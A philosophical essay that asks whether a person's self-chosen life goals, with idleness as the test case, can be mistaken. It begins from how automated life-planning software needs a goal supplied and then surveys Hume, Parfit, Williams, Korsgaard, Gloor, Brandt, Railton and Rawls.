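# Who should set a person's life goals, and can self-chosen goals be wrong?

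## How an automated planner raises the question

A life goal is an aim that organises a large part of a person's life over years, such as bringing up children, building a business, playing the cello well or retiring at fifty. Most people expect to choose such aims for themselves, but most also think that others sometimes choose badly, and many think they did so themselves when younger. These beliefs are in tension. If the choice belongs to the person, it is unclear by what standard anyone could call it a mistake. And if there is such a standard, why should the person choose, rather than whoever understands the standard best? Moral philosophers have worked on parts of this problem under separate names, chiefly the rationality of ends, well-being (how well a life goes for the person who lives it), autonomy and paternalism.

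The problem is much older than computers. Mintoff (2009) cites Aristotle's claim in the *Eudemian Ethics* that everyone who can live by his own choice should adopt a goal for the good life and keep it in view in all he does, because having no such goal is a sign of folly. As stated, the claim does not specify which goal to adopt.

An automated planner is a program that takes a starting situation, a set of possible actions and a goal, and searches for actions that reach the goal. Somebody has to supply the goal before the search can begin. If people supply their own, someone will eventually enter "be idle", which raises the questions of who has the authority to set that goal and whether it can be wrong.

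### What a planner takes as given

*Free Life Planner (FLP)* is an undated description of software by the programmer Andrew Dougherty, from his free-software project FRDCSA. It includes a three-step plan for a shopping trip: take the bus at 19.25, buy groceries for an hour, and take the bus back at 20.25. Each step has a cost of 1.

To produce something like this, a program needs a starting state, which is a list of facts such as where the user is and how much money he has. It also needs a set of actions, each with conditions that must hold before anyone can perform it and effects that hold afterwards. For example, riding the bus requires the user to be at the stop with the fare, and afterwards he is at another stop with less money. Finally, the program needs a goal, such as the user being back home with the groceries bought. It checks which actions the starting state allows and works out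 the state each one would lead to. It repeats this from each new state until it finds a chain of actions that ends in a state matching the goal, and that chain is the plan. Practical planners use shortcuts because the number of chains grows very fast, but they need the same three inputs.

Conditions and goals can be quite exact. In Dougherty's software, an appointment can be completed only within its time window. A goal can also include a number. Dougherty's *The Free Life Planner* gives the example of a meal plan that must end with the eater's saturated fat at 20 grams or less.

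A planner can detect many faults. It can show that a step is impossible because the shop shuts before the bus arrives, that a more efficient series of steps reaches the same goal, that a goal is out of reach, or that two goals exclude each other. These results depend on the facts in the model, which in the sample shopping trip treats both bus rides as taking no time. But the program judges every action and outcome by comparing it with the goal, so it will always accept a reachable goal that conflicts with nothing else in the input, however foolish that goal is. To rank the goals themselves, it would need another standard, such as a second goal or a table of priorities. Somebody has to supply that standard too, and it could also be foolish.

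### Two systems built around the user's goals

Dougherty was homeless off and on for five years and began writing the program to fix his own situation, as he recounts in FRDCSA's *Free Life Planner*. He means it for people who are poor, ill, disabled or homeless. His *Temporal Planning and Inferencing for Personal Task Management with SPSE2* describes an early version, SPSE2, in which users type their goals in ordinary language, link them (one goal depends on another, or makes it easier) and add costs and deadlines. The software translates all this into the standard input language for planners and returns a plan. Users can mark a goal as complete, cancelled or "ridiculous"; the program does not judge a goal ridiculous itself. A planned feature would let users declare which moral systems they accept, so that the software could test plans against them. The later financial planner produces three-month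 cash-flow forecasts. A user can move, drop or change single payments and run the planner again to find out how long the money will last.

So far, the user has set the goal and the machine has found the means. That division is less clear in the Action Planner, which FRDCSA's *Action-Planner* identifies as the precursor of the Free Life Planner. FRDCSA's *Free Life Planning Coach Software*, which carries an update from April 2011, explains that users of SPSE2 accumulated more goals than any plan could satisfy, and that the software could not determine which mattered most. Dougherty therefore wanted default priorities. Learning to prevent a stroke would outrank buying a large television, unless special circumstances overrode the default, such as the television being for a patient dying in a hospice.

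The Action Planner also adds goals of its own. Dougherty's worked example is an invented teacher, John Doe, who has diabetes, a student loan of 3,000, a medical debt of 500 and one stated goal, to be self-reliant. From these facts, the program concludes that John Doe "should" have a financial plan as a goal, then lists that plan among the goals he has. It concludes the same "should" for his father, his brother, two friends and his mother. The input recorded that his mother was dead, but the rule evidently didn't take this into account. Dougherty presented the program as partly built, so the error matters little in itself, but it shows that the "should" came from a rule a programmer wrote. FRDCSA also mentions a plan to map "all the sane goals an individual might have", and whoever makes that map will have to decide whether to include goals such as idleness. In FRDCSA's *Free Life Planning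 Coach Software Update*, Dougherty reports that he has turned several texts on how to live into logical rules, which he expects to help with the selection of goals.

Dougherty insists that using the program is voluntary. The software is to honour the wishes of people who do not want it, and FRDCSA writes that "Informed consent is the key here". FRDCSA's *The Free Life Planner* promises that users keep full autonomy. But consenting to use a planner gives a person less control than setting its goal, because the program can still give him a goal he never entered.

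His reply to a worry about free will has a similar gap. He writes that if his life depended on a game of chess, he would trust a computer to play it. That is sensible, but the rules of chess define what counts as winning. FRDCSA describes the project's aim as treating the world as a "game" and winning it by proving that bad things don't happen to people, but no rule defines which things in a life are bad. Dougherty designed SPSE2 partly for people whose disabilities impair their "executive skills", and the list of those skills that he quotes includes defining goals. Some of the people who most need the planner will therefore have the most trouble giving it goals, the one input it can't work without.

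The Free Life Planner is useful as a worked-out design, but it offers little evidence about results. FRDCSA claims the system has proved effective for homeless people but gives no data, lists version 1.0 as still in development, and calls the success stories fictitious in its companion description.

Nag and Jain (2019), of the University of California, Irvine, propose a narrower system called personal health navigation, which works much like a driver's satellite navigator. The system starts with a "user-specified health goal", estimates the user's present state of health from sensors and records, breaks the goal into intermediate states, and gives the user the next step. New measurements update the estimate and the cycle repeats. When the user reaches the goal, the system works to keep her there. For a healthy pregnancy, experts would divide the task into six stages, from preconception to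 the weeks after birth. The first stage requires adequate nutrition, which breaks down into particular nutrients. If breakfast supplies too little iron, later meals have to make it up.

The designers have to decide which of a user's many wants counts as her goal, even though she seems to have full authority over it here. Nag and Jain say that the model of the user must include irrational behaviour and moments when temptation overrides "true long-term goals", and that the system should find the right time and medium to prompt the desired action. So the goal the user typed in January outranks what she wants in front of the fridge in March. Someone trying to protect her heart may be grateful for that. But the design doesn't favour effort over leisure. If a user's long-term goal were leisure, the system would have to treat an offer of overtime as a temptation.

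### A plan for an idle week

As a goal, idleness means deliberately keeping time free of work, projects and self-improvement. A holiday taken to return to work refreshed is rest rather than idleness, because it still serves work. The interesting case is idleness as a final goal, which a person wants for its own sake.

Take an invented user. She is awake 16 hours a day, so her week has 112 waking hours. Living costs her 300 a week, she can earn 20 an hour, and chores take 10 hours. She asks the planner for as much free time as possible with the bills paid. If *w* is her hours of paid work, the planner has to make

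free time = 112 − 10 − *w*

as large as it can, on condition that 20*w* is at least 300. The smallest value of *w* that meets the condition is 15. The plan is 15 hours of work and 87 free hours.

Some other plans are plainly bad, given her goal. Ten hours of work would leave her 100 short every week. Twenty hours would cover the bills but use up five free hours to earn money she has no use for. If she insisted on 95 free hours, the planner would report that no plan exists. If her goal were instead to save as much money as possible, with the rest of the input unchanged, the planner would return 102 hours of work, no free time and 1,740 saved each week. Most people would think that plan mad, but the search that produced it is as sound as the first.

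A person who wishes to be idle might work 15 hours a week and look lazy, but the same wish can also lead her to work full time. Suppose she wants a long stretch without paid work and decides she needs 390,000 for it. At 40 hours a week she earns 800, spends 300 and saves 500, or 26,000 a year. Without interest, she has the full sum after 15 years, and it lasts 25 more at her present cost of living. During those 15 years she has 62 free hours a week, and her neighbours think of her as a hard worker.

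Over the forty years, both plans give her the same amount of free time, 180,960 hours. Without interest, she needs 780 hours of work to fund each year of living, whenever she does them. A planner set to maximise total free time would have no reason to prefer either plan. Interest on her savings would favour working hard early, and a serious risk of dying young would favour the 15-hour week.

A goal of idleness is therefore different from lazy conduct. A person can also be lazy without having idleness as a goal, like a student who badly wants to pass an exam but spends the month before it on the sofa.

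### Four idle people

Very different people could type "be idle" into the goal field, and four invented ones cover most of what is in dispute.

The contented idler knows what else she could do, has thought about it, and lives on her own savings. She might be the woman of the last example in her sixteenth year. The discouraged idler had few chances, tried for several, failed each time and gave up. The unwell idler wants nothing because she is depressed or exhausted, and it is doubtful whether she has chosen idleness at all; the entry may only mean that she has no other wish. The supported idler may be as cheerful and reflective as the contented one, but other people pay for him or do the work he leaves undone. If his sister has the same weekly figures as above, pays his 300 a week and does his 10 hours of chores, he has 112 free hours and hers fall from 87 to 62.

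The planner receives the same entry from all four. It can respond only to differences that somebody has written into the starting state or the actions, and even those may not help. If the discouraged man's file includes his record of rejections, the planner will treat it as information about his odds of finding work, and poor odds make giving up look efficient. The search does not account for the possibility that the rejections are why he stopped wanting a job. Aristotle's advice was for people who can live by their own choice, and it is unclear whether this man can.

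### Three questions, and three meanings of "wrong"

People arguing about someone like the supported idler tend to treat three questions as one: who may choose the goal, whether that choice can be mistaken, and what other people may do if it is. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

A football referee has the authority to award a penalty, but if the replay shows there was no foul, the decision was wrong even though the penalty stands. Similarly, the contented idler's time and savings are hers to use, but she may say at seventy that stopping work was a mistake, without denying that the choice was hers. Her regret would make no sense if having the authority to decide made a decision correct.

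Being right about what is good for someone does not confer authority over his choices either. A friend may be right that the discouraged man would be happier in a workshop with a patient employer. That is worth telling him, but it does not entitle the friend to sign the contract in the man's name. Some of the usual arguments for personal authority do not depend on the claim that people know best what is good for them.

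Settling both of these points also doesn't determine what others may do. Short of force, they can ask, argue, offer something better, or decline to help. A doctor can offer the unwell idler treatment for depression without deciding what she should live for. A real job offer gives the discouraged man another option without overriding his choice. The supported idler's sister may stop paying even if idleness suits him perfectly. She doesn't have to prove that he has made a mistake or claim a say over his goals, because the 25 hours a week are hers.

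"Wrong" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a goal is irrational because it fails some standard of reasoning, for instance by conflicting with another of the person's aims or resting on a belief they have good reason to drop. Philosophers disagree about whether a final goal, taken alone, can be irrational. "Wrong" can also mean that the goal is bad for the person, so that their life goes worse for them than it would with some other goal. What counts as worse depends on the theory of well-being. Or it can mean that the goal is immoral because it wrongs other people or neglects what the person owes them.

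A goal can be wrong in one of these senses without being wrong in the others. The supported idler may have consistent aims and a delightful life, but his arrangement is immoral if it exploits his sister. The discouraged man's surrender may be a reasonable response to his odds and harm nobody else, yet leave him with a worse life than he could have had. Someone who wants to spend a year completely idle and also become fluent in Japanese that year has aims that cannot both succeed, though drifting between them may do him little harm and wrongs no one. A planner would detect this last fault, since no plan satisfies both aims. It would need a standard of well-being or morality in its input to detect the other two, and someone would have to choose that standard.

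## Can a final goal be irrational?

Many philosophers think human reasoning has the same limit as an automated planner. On this view, people can reason about means and facts, but when someone wants something for its own sake, no reasoning can show that the want is a mistake. The usual source for this view is a short section of David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40).

### Hume's argument

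Hume argues that reason alone never moves anyone to act, and that it never opposes a "passion", his word for desires and emotions. Some reasoning, such as mathematics, deals only with relations between ideas, and though useful, it doesn't move people by itself. A merchant, for example, adds up an account because he wants to know what sum will settle the debt. Other reasoning deals with matters of fact, especially causes and effects. Learning that one thing causes another makes no difference to someone who cares about neither. The prospect of pleasure or pain supplies the impulse to act, and reasoning only directs that impulse towards whatever would bring the pleasure or prevent the pain.

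Hume infers that reason cannot restrain a desire either, because only a contrary impulse can do that and reason supplies none. People who feel torn between reason and passion are therefore torn between two passions, one of them so calm that they mistake it for reasoning. If the contented idler sometimes feels that reason requires her to get a job, Hume would say she is feeling a calm desire, perhaps for her neighbours' respect.

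Hume's second argument is that a passion cannot contradict reason because it does not represent the world. He argues that to contradict reason is to disagree with the facts, as a false belief does. Anger, in his view, is just a state a man is in, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall.

Hume's comparison of desires with height is hard to accept, because a wish to be idle is about something and a person's height is not. Later Humeans usually rely on a contrast between desire and belief instead. If a woman believes a shop is open when it is shut, her belief is mistaken, but there would be nothing wrong with her wanting it to be open. This version keeps Hume's conclusion without the claim that desires are not about anything.

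### What a Humean can still criticise

Hume accepts that people call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when the person chooses means that won't achieve the end. Even then, he says, the fault is strictly in the judgment, not the passion. No other passion is contrary to reason in his view, not even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger, or preferring a good that one admits is the lesser. So if the contented idler agreed that she would be better off as a potter and still chose idleness, Hume would not call her irrational, though her goal could still be bad for her.

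Hume's view still leaves plenty of room for criticism. If her costs are 400 a week rather than 300, her savings will run out in under 19 years instead of 25, and other people can point out the mistake. She may also be wrong about idleness itself. Perhaps she has only been idle on holiday and expects every year to feel like the first fortnight. Hume's own example is a man who wants a fruit because he thinks it is delicious, and stops wanting it when someone convinces him that it isn't. If her wish depends on the holiday feeling, learning the truth may end it too. Some philosophers go much further and ask what she would want if she were fully informed.

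Later Humeans also count conflict among a person's aims as irrational. Suppose someone prefers study to idleness, a job to study, and idleness to a job, and would pay $10 for each change she prefers. Starting idle, she pays to take up study, then to swap study for a job, then to swap the job for idleness. She ends up where she began, but $30 poorer. None of the three preferences is odd on its own, so the irrationality lies in holding all three together.

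Not every conflict between goals is a fault, though. In *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, Feldman and Hazlett argue that ambivalence, which they define as unresolved inconsistent desire, is sometimes appropriate. A woman who wants both to be idle and to be of use may be responding sensibly to two attractive lives. When one of two conflicting goals must give way, the conflict alone doesn't determine which.

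An idler with true beliefs, a workable plan and consistent aims is therefore beyond rational criticism, if Hume is right.

### Anscombe's saucer of mud

Elizabeth Anscombe doubted that a person can want just anything. In *Intention* (1957), she imagines someone who says he wants a saucer of mud. Asked what for, he replies that he doesn't want it for anything; he just wants it. His listeners will try to work out what he finds desirable about it, such as what it symbolizes or how it feels. If he rejects every suggestion and still insists that he wants the mud, Anscombe thinks the problem is that nobody can make sense of his claim, rather than that he has peculiar tastes.

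Suppose someone asks the contented idler what is desirable about idleness, and she answers "it is restful". She may mean that it will restore her energy, in which case rest is a means and one can ask what the energy is for. But if she means that idleness is calm and pleasant in itself, she has answered the question, because anyone who then asked what is good about pleasantness would misunderstand the word. Idleness as a final goal therefore passes Anscombe's test.

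But Anscombe's question is easy to satisfy, since most people can see what is attractive about heroin. An answer shows that a goal is intelligible, but leaves open whether restfulness is enough to organise 25 years around. The question is more revealing about the unwell idler, because "I don't want anything else" doesn't name anything desirable about idleness. If that is all she can say, idleness probably isn't one of her final goals.

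Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, proposes a stricter standard than Anscombe's, under which it is irrational to desire something that is in no respect worth desiring, and more so if it is worth avoiding. A person could sincerely answer Anscombe's question about how the thing looks to them and still be wrong by Parfit's standard, because the thing may not in fact be worth wanting. Parfit uses "irrational" broadly, for any desire open to rational criticism, and treats irrationality as a matter of degree.

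Parfit applies the standard generously. Thomas Nagel imagined someone who wants there to be parsley on the moon because he likes the idea, and Parfit calls this "an excellent whim". He also exempts likes and dislikes of physical sensations, such as his own love of cold showers, which other people hate. By the same reasoning, someone who simply likes how an empty afternoon feels should not count as irrational.

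### Indifference to future Tuesdays

To refute Hume, Parfit needs an example of a desire that is irrational even though the person has no false beliefs. He imagines a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he doesn't care about any that will happen on a future Tuesday. The man would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one who suffers, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

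Parfit argues that the man prefers the worse of two pains for no reason, since the day of the week is not a reason to prefer it. He thinks Hume was wrong to assume that reasoning concerns only beliefs. There are also reasons for acting, and Parfit holds that a desire can be irrational because it provides no such reason.

Sharon Street replied to Parfit in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She points out that Parfit's man arranges his own agony before Tuesday, then on Tuesday would undo the arrangement if he could, so he is a poor example of someone with coherent values. She instead imagines a coherent man, Indy, whose attitude does not change when Tuesday comes. During a Tuesday operation he feels the pain but is detached from it, rather like a monk walking on hot coals. Described in this much detail, Indy does not obviously make a mistake. Richard Chappell summarises and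 answers Street's argument in a blog post, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009).

Chappell objects that Indy may hardly suffer on Tuesdays, in which case his preference is ordinary. To rule this out, Chappell has Indy choose between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. A machine ensures that he would fully experience the Tuesday suffering, if necessary by making him believe that it is Wednesday. If Indy still chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit said, but if he chooses Wednesday, he cares about Tuesday suffering after all.

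Street could accept the second result. A man who chooses the machine on Tuesday, and whose values all support that choice, would be very strange, but he would not have violated any standard of his own. Chappell acknowledges that his verdict is intuitive. Most people share the intuition, which gives it some weight. But someone who doubts that any standard exists apart from a person's own values will still want to know what the man got wrong.

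Parfit's clearest examples all involve an arbitrary line, such as caring about people only if they live within a mile of one's home. The contented idler draws no such line. A more realistic worry is that she cares too little about her later years. In *Rationality and Time*, Parfit (1984) describes Proximus, who knowingly accepts worse pains later to avoid milder ones soon, and doesn't regret being this way. The idler would resemble him if she took an hour off now even though working that hour would, thanks to interest, give her two free hours in fifteen years.

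Parfit shows that someone who thinks rationality means looking after one's own interests cannot criticise caring less about a later free hour by pointing out that it will be just as enjoyable. The same reasoning would condemn caring specially about oneself, because another person's pain is just as painful as one's own.

### Whether means need reasons for ends

A Humean who tells the idler to work 15 hours a week rather than 10 assumes that people ought to take the means to their ends. Korsgaard (2008) argues in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* that nobody is entitled to assume this unless there are also requirements about which ends to have.

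Korsgaard begins from the point that a requirement can guide people only if they can fail to meet it. If a person's end is whatever he wants most, and his behaviour shows what he wants most, then the student who spent the month before his exam on the sofa had lying there as his end, and he took effective means to it. On this account nobody ever fails to take the means to his end. We can say that the student failed only if we also make a claim about his ends, namely that he had reason to pursue the exam even while the sofa attracted him more. Korsgaard traces the authority of such claims to autonomy, because a person who commits himself to an end makes it a law for himself.

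Hume can describe the student without this. He says that what people call strength of mind is the calm passions prevailing over the violent ones, and the student lacks it. But Hume can't also call the student irrational, which Korsgaard thinks people mean to do.

Several philosophers resist her next step, from a requirement about means to required ends. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* starts from a simpler account, on which a person has an instrumental reason to do something if it is a means to what they want. *The normative source of Kantian hypothetical imperatives* objects that Korsgaard's reading of Kant conflates the norms of instrumental reasoning with those of morality. John Broome has argued that the requirement is either to take the means or to give up the end. The student violates this requirement if he does neither, though nothing requires him to want to pass. The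 discouraged idler meets it because he gave up his end. Finlay (2023), in *Against All Reason*, is sceptical that there is an instrumental norm at all.

If Korsgaard is right, it is unstable to judge means while staying neutral about ends. Her conclusion implies that some ends are required, but it leaves open whether someone who meets those requirements may be idle the rest of the time.

### Choosing a final goal for a reason

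Choosing a final goal seems puzzling. If someone adopts a goal for a reason, that reason looks like the real goal and the new one like a means to it. In *Choosing Ends* (1994), David Schmidtz answers by separating the reason for adopting a goal from the reason for pursuing it afterwards.

Suppose a young woman wants a vocation. To have one, she must come to care about something in particular for its own sake. She adopts nursing as a goal in order to have a vocation, but at work she looks after patients for their own sake. Schmidtz calls her original goal a "maieutic" end, from the Greek for midwifery, because a person achieves it by acquiring further ends.

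The contented idler may have chosen idleness in the same way. Perhaps she wanted a life she wasn't always trying to escape, and after fifteen years of full-time work she concluded that idleness would provide it. If idleness leaves her as restless as her job did, her critics can rightly say that she chose her final goal badly, judged by the aim that led her to adopt it.

Schmidtz's account shows that a goal can be open to criticism even if it is final. This is less of a problem for Hume's view, because the goal is still judged by another of the person's own aims. If we then ask whether she was right to want a life she wouldn't try to escape, a Humean will say that it depends on what else she wants.

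### Williams on internal reasons

The same dispute arises when other people tell an idler that she has a reason to work. In *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), Bernard Williams argued that a person has a reason to do something only if she could become motivated to do it by deliberating soundly from motives she already has. He called such reasons internal. Her existing motives include her values, loyalties, projects and emotional habits as well as her cravings.

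Sound deliberation corrects errors. In Williams's example, a man wants a gin and tonic and believes the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. He has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, even if he thinks he does. Deliberation can also add reasons, because imagining an option properly may reveal that it appeals to something the person cares about. The discouraged idler may sincerely deny that he has any reason to try the workshop with the patient employer, but he has one if he still takes pride in making things and would want the job once he pictured a day there.

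Williams's hard case is Owen Wingrave, from a story by Henry James. Owen's family insists that he has a reason to join the army, because the men of the family have always been soldiers. Owen has no motive that would lead him to join, and he hates everything about military life. Williams thinks the family's claim is false, however strongly they hold it. A contented idler whose relatives tell her to make something of herself could be in Owen's position.

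The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)* (1998) contrasts this view with Kant's, on which knowing that something is right gives a person a reason to do it, whatever she desires. Williams called such reasons external and denied that they exist.

Realists answer that he is wrong to start from a person's desires. Parfit observes that his reason for reading a book is usually that it is witty or otherwise worth reading, not that he wants to read it. The reason may still depend on a desire, as when a book explains the causes of the First World War and only someone curious about them has reason to read it. But some desires may be rationally required, and a person who lacked them would still have the reasons that go with them. On this view, if no amount of thought could make a man care about his agony next Tuesday, something is wrong with him, and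 he still has a reason to avoid it.

Williams replied that if the idler cannot come to want to work by reasoning from anything she cares about, her relatives can still call her selfish or foolish, or say that things would go better if she worked. He thought that telling her she also has a reason to work only adds pressure. The two sides disagree about whether a reason must be able to move the person who has it. Williams thought it must, because people act for reasons. Realists require only that it would move her if she responded to reasons as she should.

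### What it means to call a goal mistaken

Suppose the idler's brother tells her that her goal is a mistake. The meaning of his claim depends on what value is, and there are four main accounts of value.

If he is a realist like Parfit, he means that her goal conflicts with facts about what is worth wanting, and that these facts do not depend on anyone's attitudes. She could be wrong even if she and everyone else approved of the goal.

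Constructivists accept that such claims can be true but hold that their truth depends on the standpoint of the person who has the goal. In Street's version, the brother is right only if idleness conflicts with something that follows from his sister's own values. This implies that a perfectly coherent idler makes no mistake. It also implies that a perfectly coherent Caligula who values torture makes none, and critics regard this as a serious problem for the theory. Korsgaard's Kantian version avoids that result by holding that some requirements follow from every standpoint. Kant himself thought that one of these requirements forbids people to neglect their talents.

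Expressivists think the brother is voicing an attitude, not describing a fact. Parfit (2006) discusses how R. M. Hare explained this idea to a friend who was convinced that nothing matters. Hare said that calling something important expresses concern about it, so one can always ask whose concern it is. The friend turned out to care about several things, as nearly everyone does. An expressivist can still call a goal mistaken and argue about it, but in doing so he expresses his own attitude. The unwell idler poses a problem for Hare's reply because she may really have very few concerns left.

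Error theorists, following J. L. Mackie's *Ethics* (1977), agree with realists about what the brother's claim means but deny that anything could make it true. They therefore consider both his claim and the claim that she has chosen correctly to be false.

Lukas Gloor develops an anti-realist position in detail in *The Life-Goals Framework*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Gloor uses "life goal" more narrowly than usual, to mean an objective that someone wants for its own sake and pursues with an "optimizing mindset". Someone with this mindset guards the objective against change, cares about it in all parts of life, and looks for better ways to achieve it. Gloor calls aims that people pursue less strategically, usually to satisfy some need, "life plans".

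Gloor holds that what is good for people has to appeal to them by their own standards, and that there is no objectively correct career or lifestyle. One option he lists, earning an adequate living in as few hours as possible, is close to the plan with 15 hours of work. People can compare such options objectively only after they have chosen the criteria.

He still thinks that some life goals are "ill-inspired", for instance because they rest on false beliefs or bad philosophical arguments. He also describes a woman with agoraphobia whose life goal is to spend happy moments near her house. She seems to have adopted the goal to cope with her fear, and he is inclined to call it unhealthily limiting, but admits he finds it hard to explain what that means. He leans strongly towards respecting people's goals, but he has more doubts when someone has not considered the alternatives, could not state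 the opposing view well enough to pass for a believer in it, and is distressed by the goal.

The contented idler does well on these tests, while the discouraged and unwell idlers have reason to reconsider their goals. Two parts of the framework are harder to defend. Gloor requires the ideal behind a life goal to be "sufficiently ambitious" and excludes the ideal of being a lazy, weak-willed person. This is harmless as a definition, but criticizing such a person would require a standard that his anti-realism does not supply. "Unhealthily limiting" raises the same difficulty. Gloor can explain this criticism in terms of the agoraphobic woman's own motives if he means that she would want more from life without her fear. But if he means that her life would be too small even if she never came to want more, he is relying on a standard outside her motives. Gloor also argues against realism only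 in earlier essays, so a realist has no reason to concede the main point here.

### Whether regret shows that there is something to get right

People lie awake wondering what to do with their lives, and they usually assume that some answers are better than others. Some later conclude that they chose badly, and regret it. Realists can argue that if nothing made a final goal right or wrong, the wondering would be pointless and the regret would be confused.

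An anti-realist can reply that regret needs some standard, but not one that is independent of everybody's values. Suppose the contented idler says at seventy that stopping work was a mistake. She may mean that idleness was duller than she expected, in which case her choice rested on a false belief of the kind Hume allows people to criticise. She may mean that she ignored something she already cared about at forty, such as teaching, and Street and Williams can both explain that. Or her values may have changed, in which case her older and younger selves disagree, and the older self is not right merely because her view came later. If she had kept working, she might have regretted that instead.

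People may also undervalue idleness when they look back. In *Rationality and Time*, Parfit imagines waking in hospital unsure whether he had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or will have one hour later today. He hopes it was the ten hours, as most people would. People care less about pains and pleasures once they are over, but Parfit notes that this doesn't apply to events that give them pride or shame. A woman of seventy will therefore tend to discount thousands of pleasant afternoons while giving full weight to the book she never wrote. Her regret may reflect how people view the past more than which life was better.

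Gloor compares deliberating about a life goal to choosing between a skiing weekend and a weekend at home. He may know how each would feel and still find the choice hard. He pictures both and redescribes them until one seems clearly right, so that the weekend at home goes from "warm and cozy" to "lazy and boring". Nobody concludes from this that there is a fact about which weekend is correct. He thinks people choose careers and life goals in much the same way, with more at stake.

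A realist will say that the comparison leaves out what makes the larger choice frightening. Someone deciding how to spend 25 years worries that she is talking herself into something, and Gloor agrees that people can rationalise by redescribing their options. Rationalising means hiding something from oneself, but what she hides could be another of her own motives, such as a wish to be useful that she finds inconvenient. The anti-realist still accepts her own motives as a standard for judging her choice.

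Regret and deliberation are therefore good evidence that people can be wrong about their final goals by standards they already hold or could come to hold. They are much weaker evidence for the realist's further claim that an idler could be mistaken even if all her motives still favoured idleness after she had thought about it as fully as she could. She would never regret her choice by her own standards, so the argument from regret cannot show that she is mistaken.

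## Judging a goal by what the person would want if better informed

Even if no final goal is irrational in itself, a goal can still be bad for the person who has it. Desire theories of well-being try to explain how without appealing to a standard outside the person. They hold that someone's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, or what she would want under certain conditions. Philosophers who accept this disagree mainly about what the conditions should be.

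### Problems with actual desires

The simplest desire theory sets no conditions on which desires count. If the contented idler wants free afternoons and gets them, her life goes better in that respect, whatever anyone else thinks of them. The theory explains why a life that suits one person can make another miserable. It also explains why well-being is more than feeling good. A man who wants loyal friends but has disloyal ones is badly off even if he never finds out.

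People often want things that do them no good. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) imagines a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill in a foreign country and craves milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk, which is hard to digest, will make him worse. Passing impulses can also mislead people, as when an employee who has just been insulted briefly wants to resign. Other desires are compulsions. Warren Quinn described a man who feels driven to turn on every radio he sees, although he doesn't want to hear anything, and it is hard to believe that doing this improves his life.

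Parfit imagined an addict who wakes every morning with an intense desire for an injection. The drug gives no pleasure, the craving hurts only if he leaves it unsatisfied for an hour, and he will always have enough of the drug. If well-being were the sum of satisfied desires, becoming this addict would improve a life by adding 365 strong, satisfied desires a year. Nearly everyone would refuse to become him. Parfit therefore considered counting only desires about a person's whole life or a large part of it. This excludes the addict's daily cravings but doesn't correct for ignorance, because people can be badly wrong about what years of something will be like. The idler's wish for 25 free years is about a large part of her life, and she could be wrong about how those years would feel.

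### What counts as being informed

Henry Sidgwick suggested in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that a person's good is what they would now desire if they correctly foresaw and fully imagined the consequences of every course of action open to them. Later philosophers developed different versions of this idea.

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), turned the idea of judging a desire by what a better-informed person would want into a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly calls the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at suitable times, without anyone praising, threatening or preaching to her. Her desire is rational if it survives this process, which Loeb (1995) sums up in Brandt's phrase "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic". For example, a man who went hungry as a child and now cannot stop saving would picture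 his bank balance and what his remaining years will cost whenever he feels the urge to save. If the urge would fade after enough repetitions, it is irrational by Brandt's test.

The test measures how facts affect a desire, but facts can change a desire without showing that it was mistaken. Allan Gibbard pointed out that vividly picturing other diners' insides might put someone off eating in company, which would hardly show that dinner with friends is a mistake. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, similarly objects that Brandt has distinguished psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones rather than rational from irrational ones. It also considers whether enough conditioning could extinguish almost any desire. Brandt answered that a desire is irrational only if repeated exposure would actually diminish it. The chapter replies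 that this is still a claim about a hypothetical treatment, so it does not distinguish what would "actually" happen from what conceivably could.

Railton uses an imaginary adviser instead of a treatment. For an actual person, A, he imagines a version, A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, unlimited powers of imagination, and no faults in his reasoning about means. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's position. Railton doesn't simply ask what A+ wants for himself, because the two have different needs. A+ has no use for more information, but he may well want A to learn more. Murphy (1999) notes that Sidgwick and Brandt leave out this second layer of wanting, and that Brandt requires knowledge only of established facts.

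Lonnie's adviser knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that clear fluids, though Lonnie will find them distasteful, will settle his stomach and even ease his homesickness. The adviser would therefore want Lonnie to want them. In Railton's account, the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and surroundings, not because the adviser thinks so. The adviser is only responding to those facts. They also explain why Tad, another dehydrated traveller who wants clear fluids and drinks them, perks up while Lonnie stays listless.

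### Rawls's life plans and the man who counts grass

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, applies Sidgwick's idea to a whole life. He argues that the plan of life a person would choose with "deliberative rationality" determines their good. This means reflecting carefully, with all the relevant facts and no errors of reasoning, on what it would be like to carry out each plan. The plan is an outline whose details the person fills in later, and a good plan keeps alternatives open where they don't yet know what they will want.

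A few rules narrow the choice before she has to weigh her desires. She should use the most effective means to her aims, and if two plans have roughly the same aims, she should prefer the one more likely to achieve them. She should also prefer a plan that achieves everything another plan does and at least one thing more, which Rawls calls the principle of inclusiveness. If these rules don't settle the choice, she must judge how much she wants each thing.

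The principle of inclusiveness seems to count against idleness, because it favours a life in which the contented idler keeps everything she has now and also plays the cello well. But the principle will seldom apply to her, since practising would take up the free time she wants. She might also say that she has no desire to play the cello, so she isn't missing anything. Rawls anticipates this reply and argues that happiness depends partly on the proportion of a person's aims that she achieves. Someone who achieves three aims out of four can raise that proportion to four out of five by adding an aim that is sure to succeed. But he concedes that there is no such gain if all her existing aims are already secure, and the aims of an idler with savings may be.

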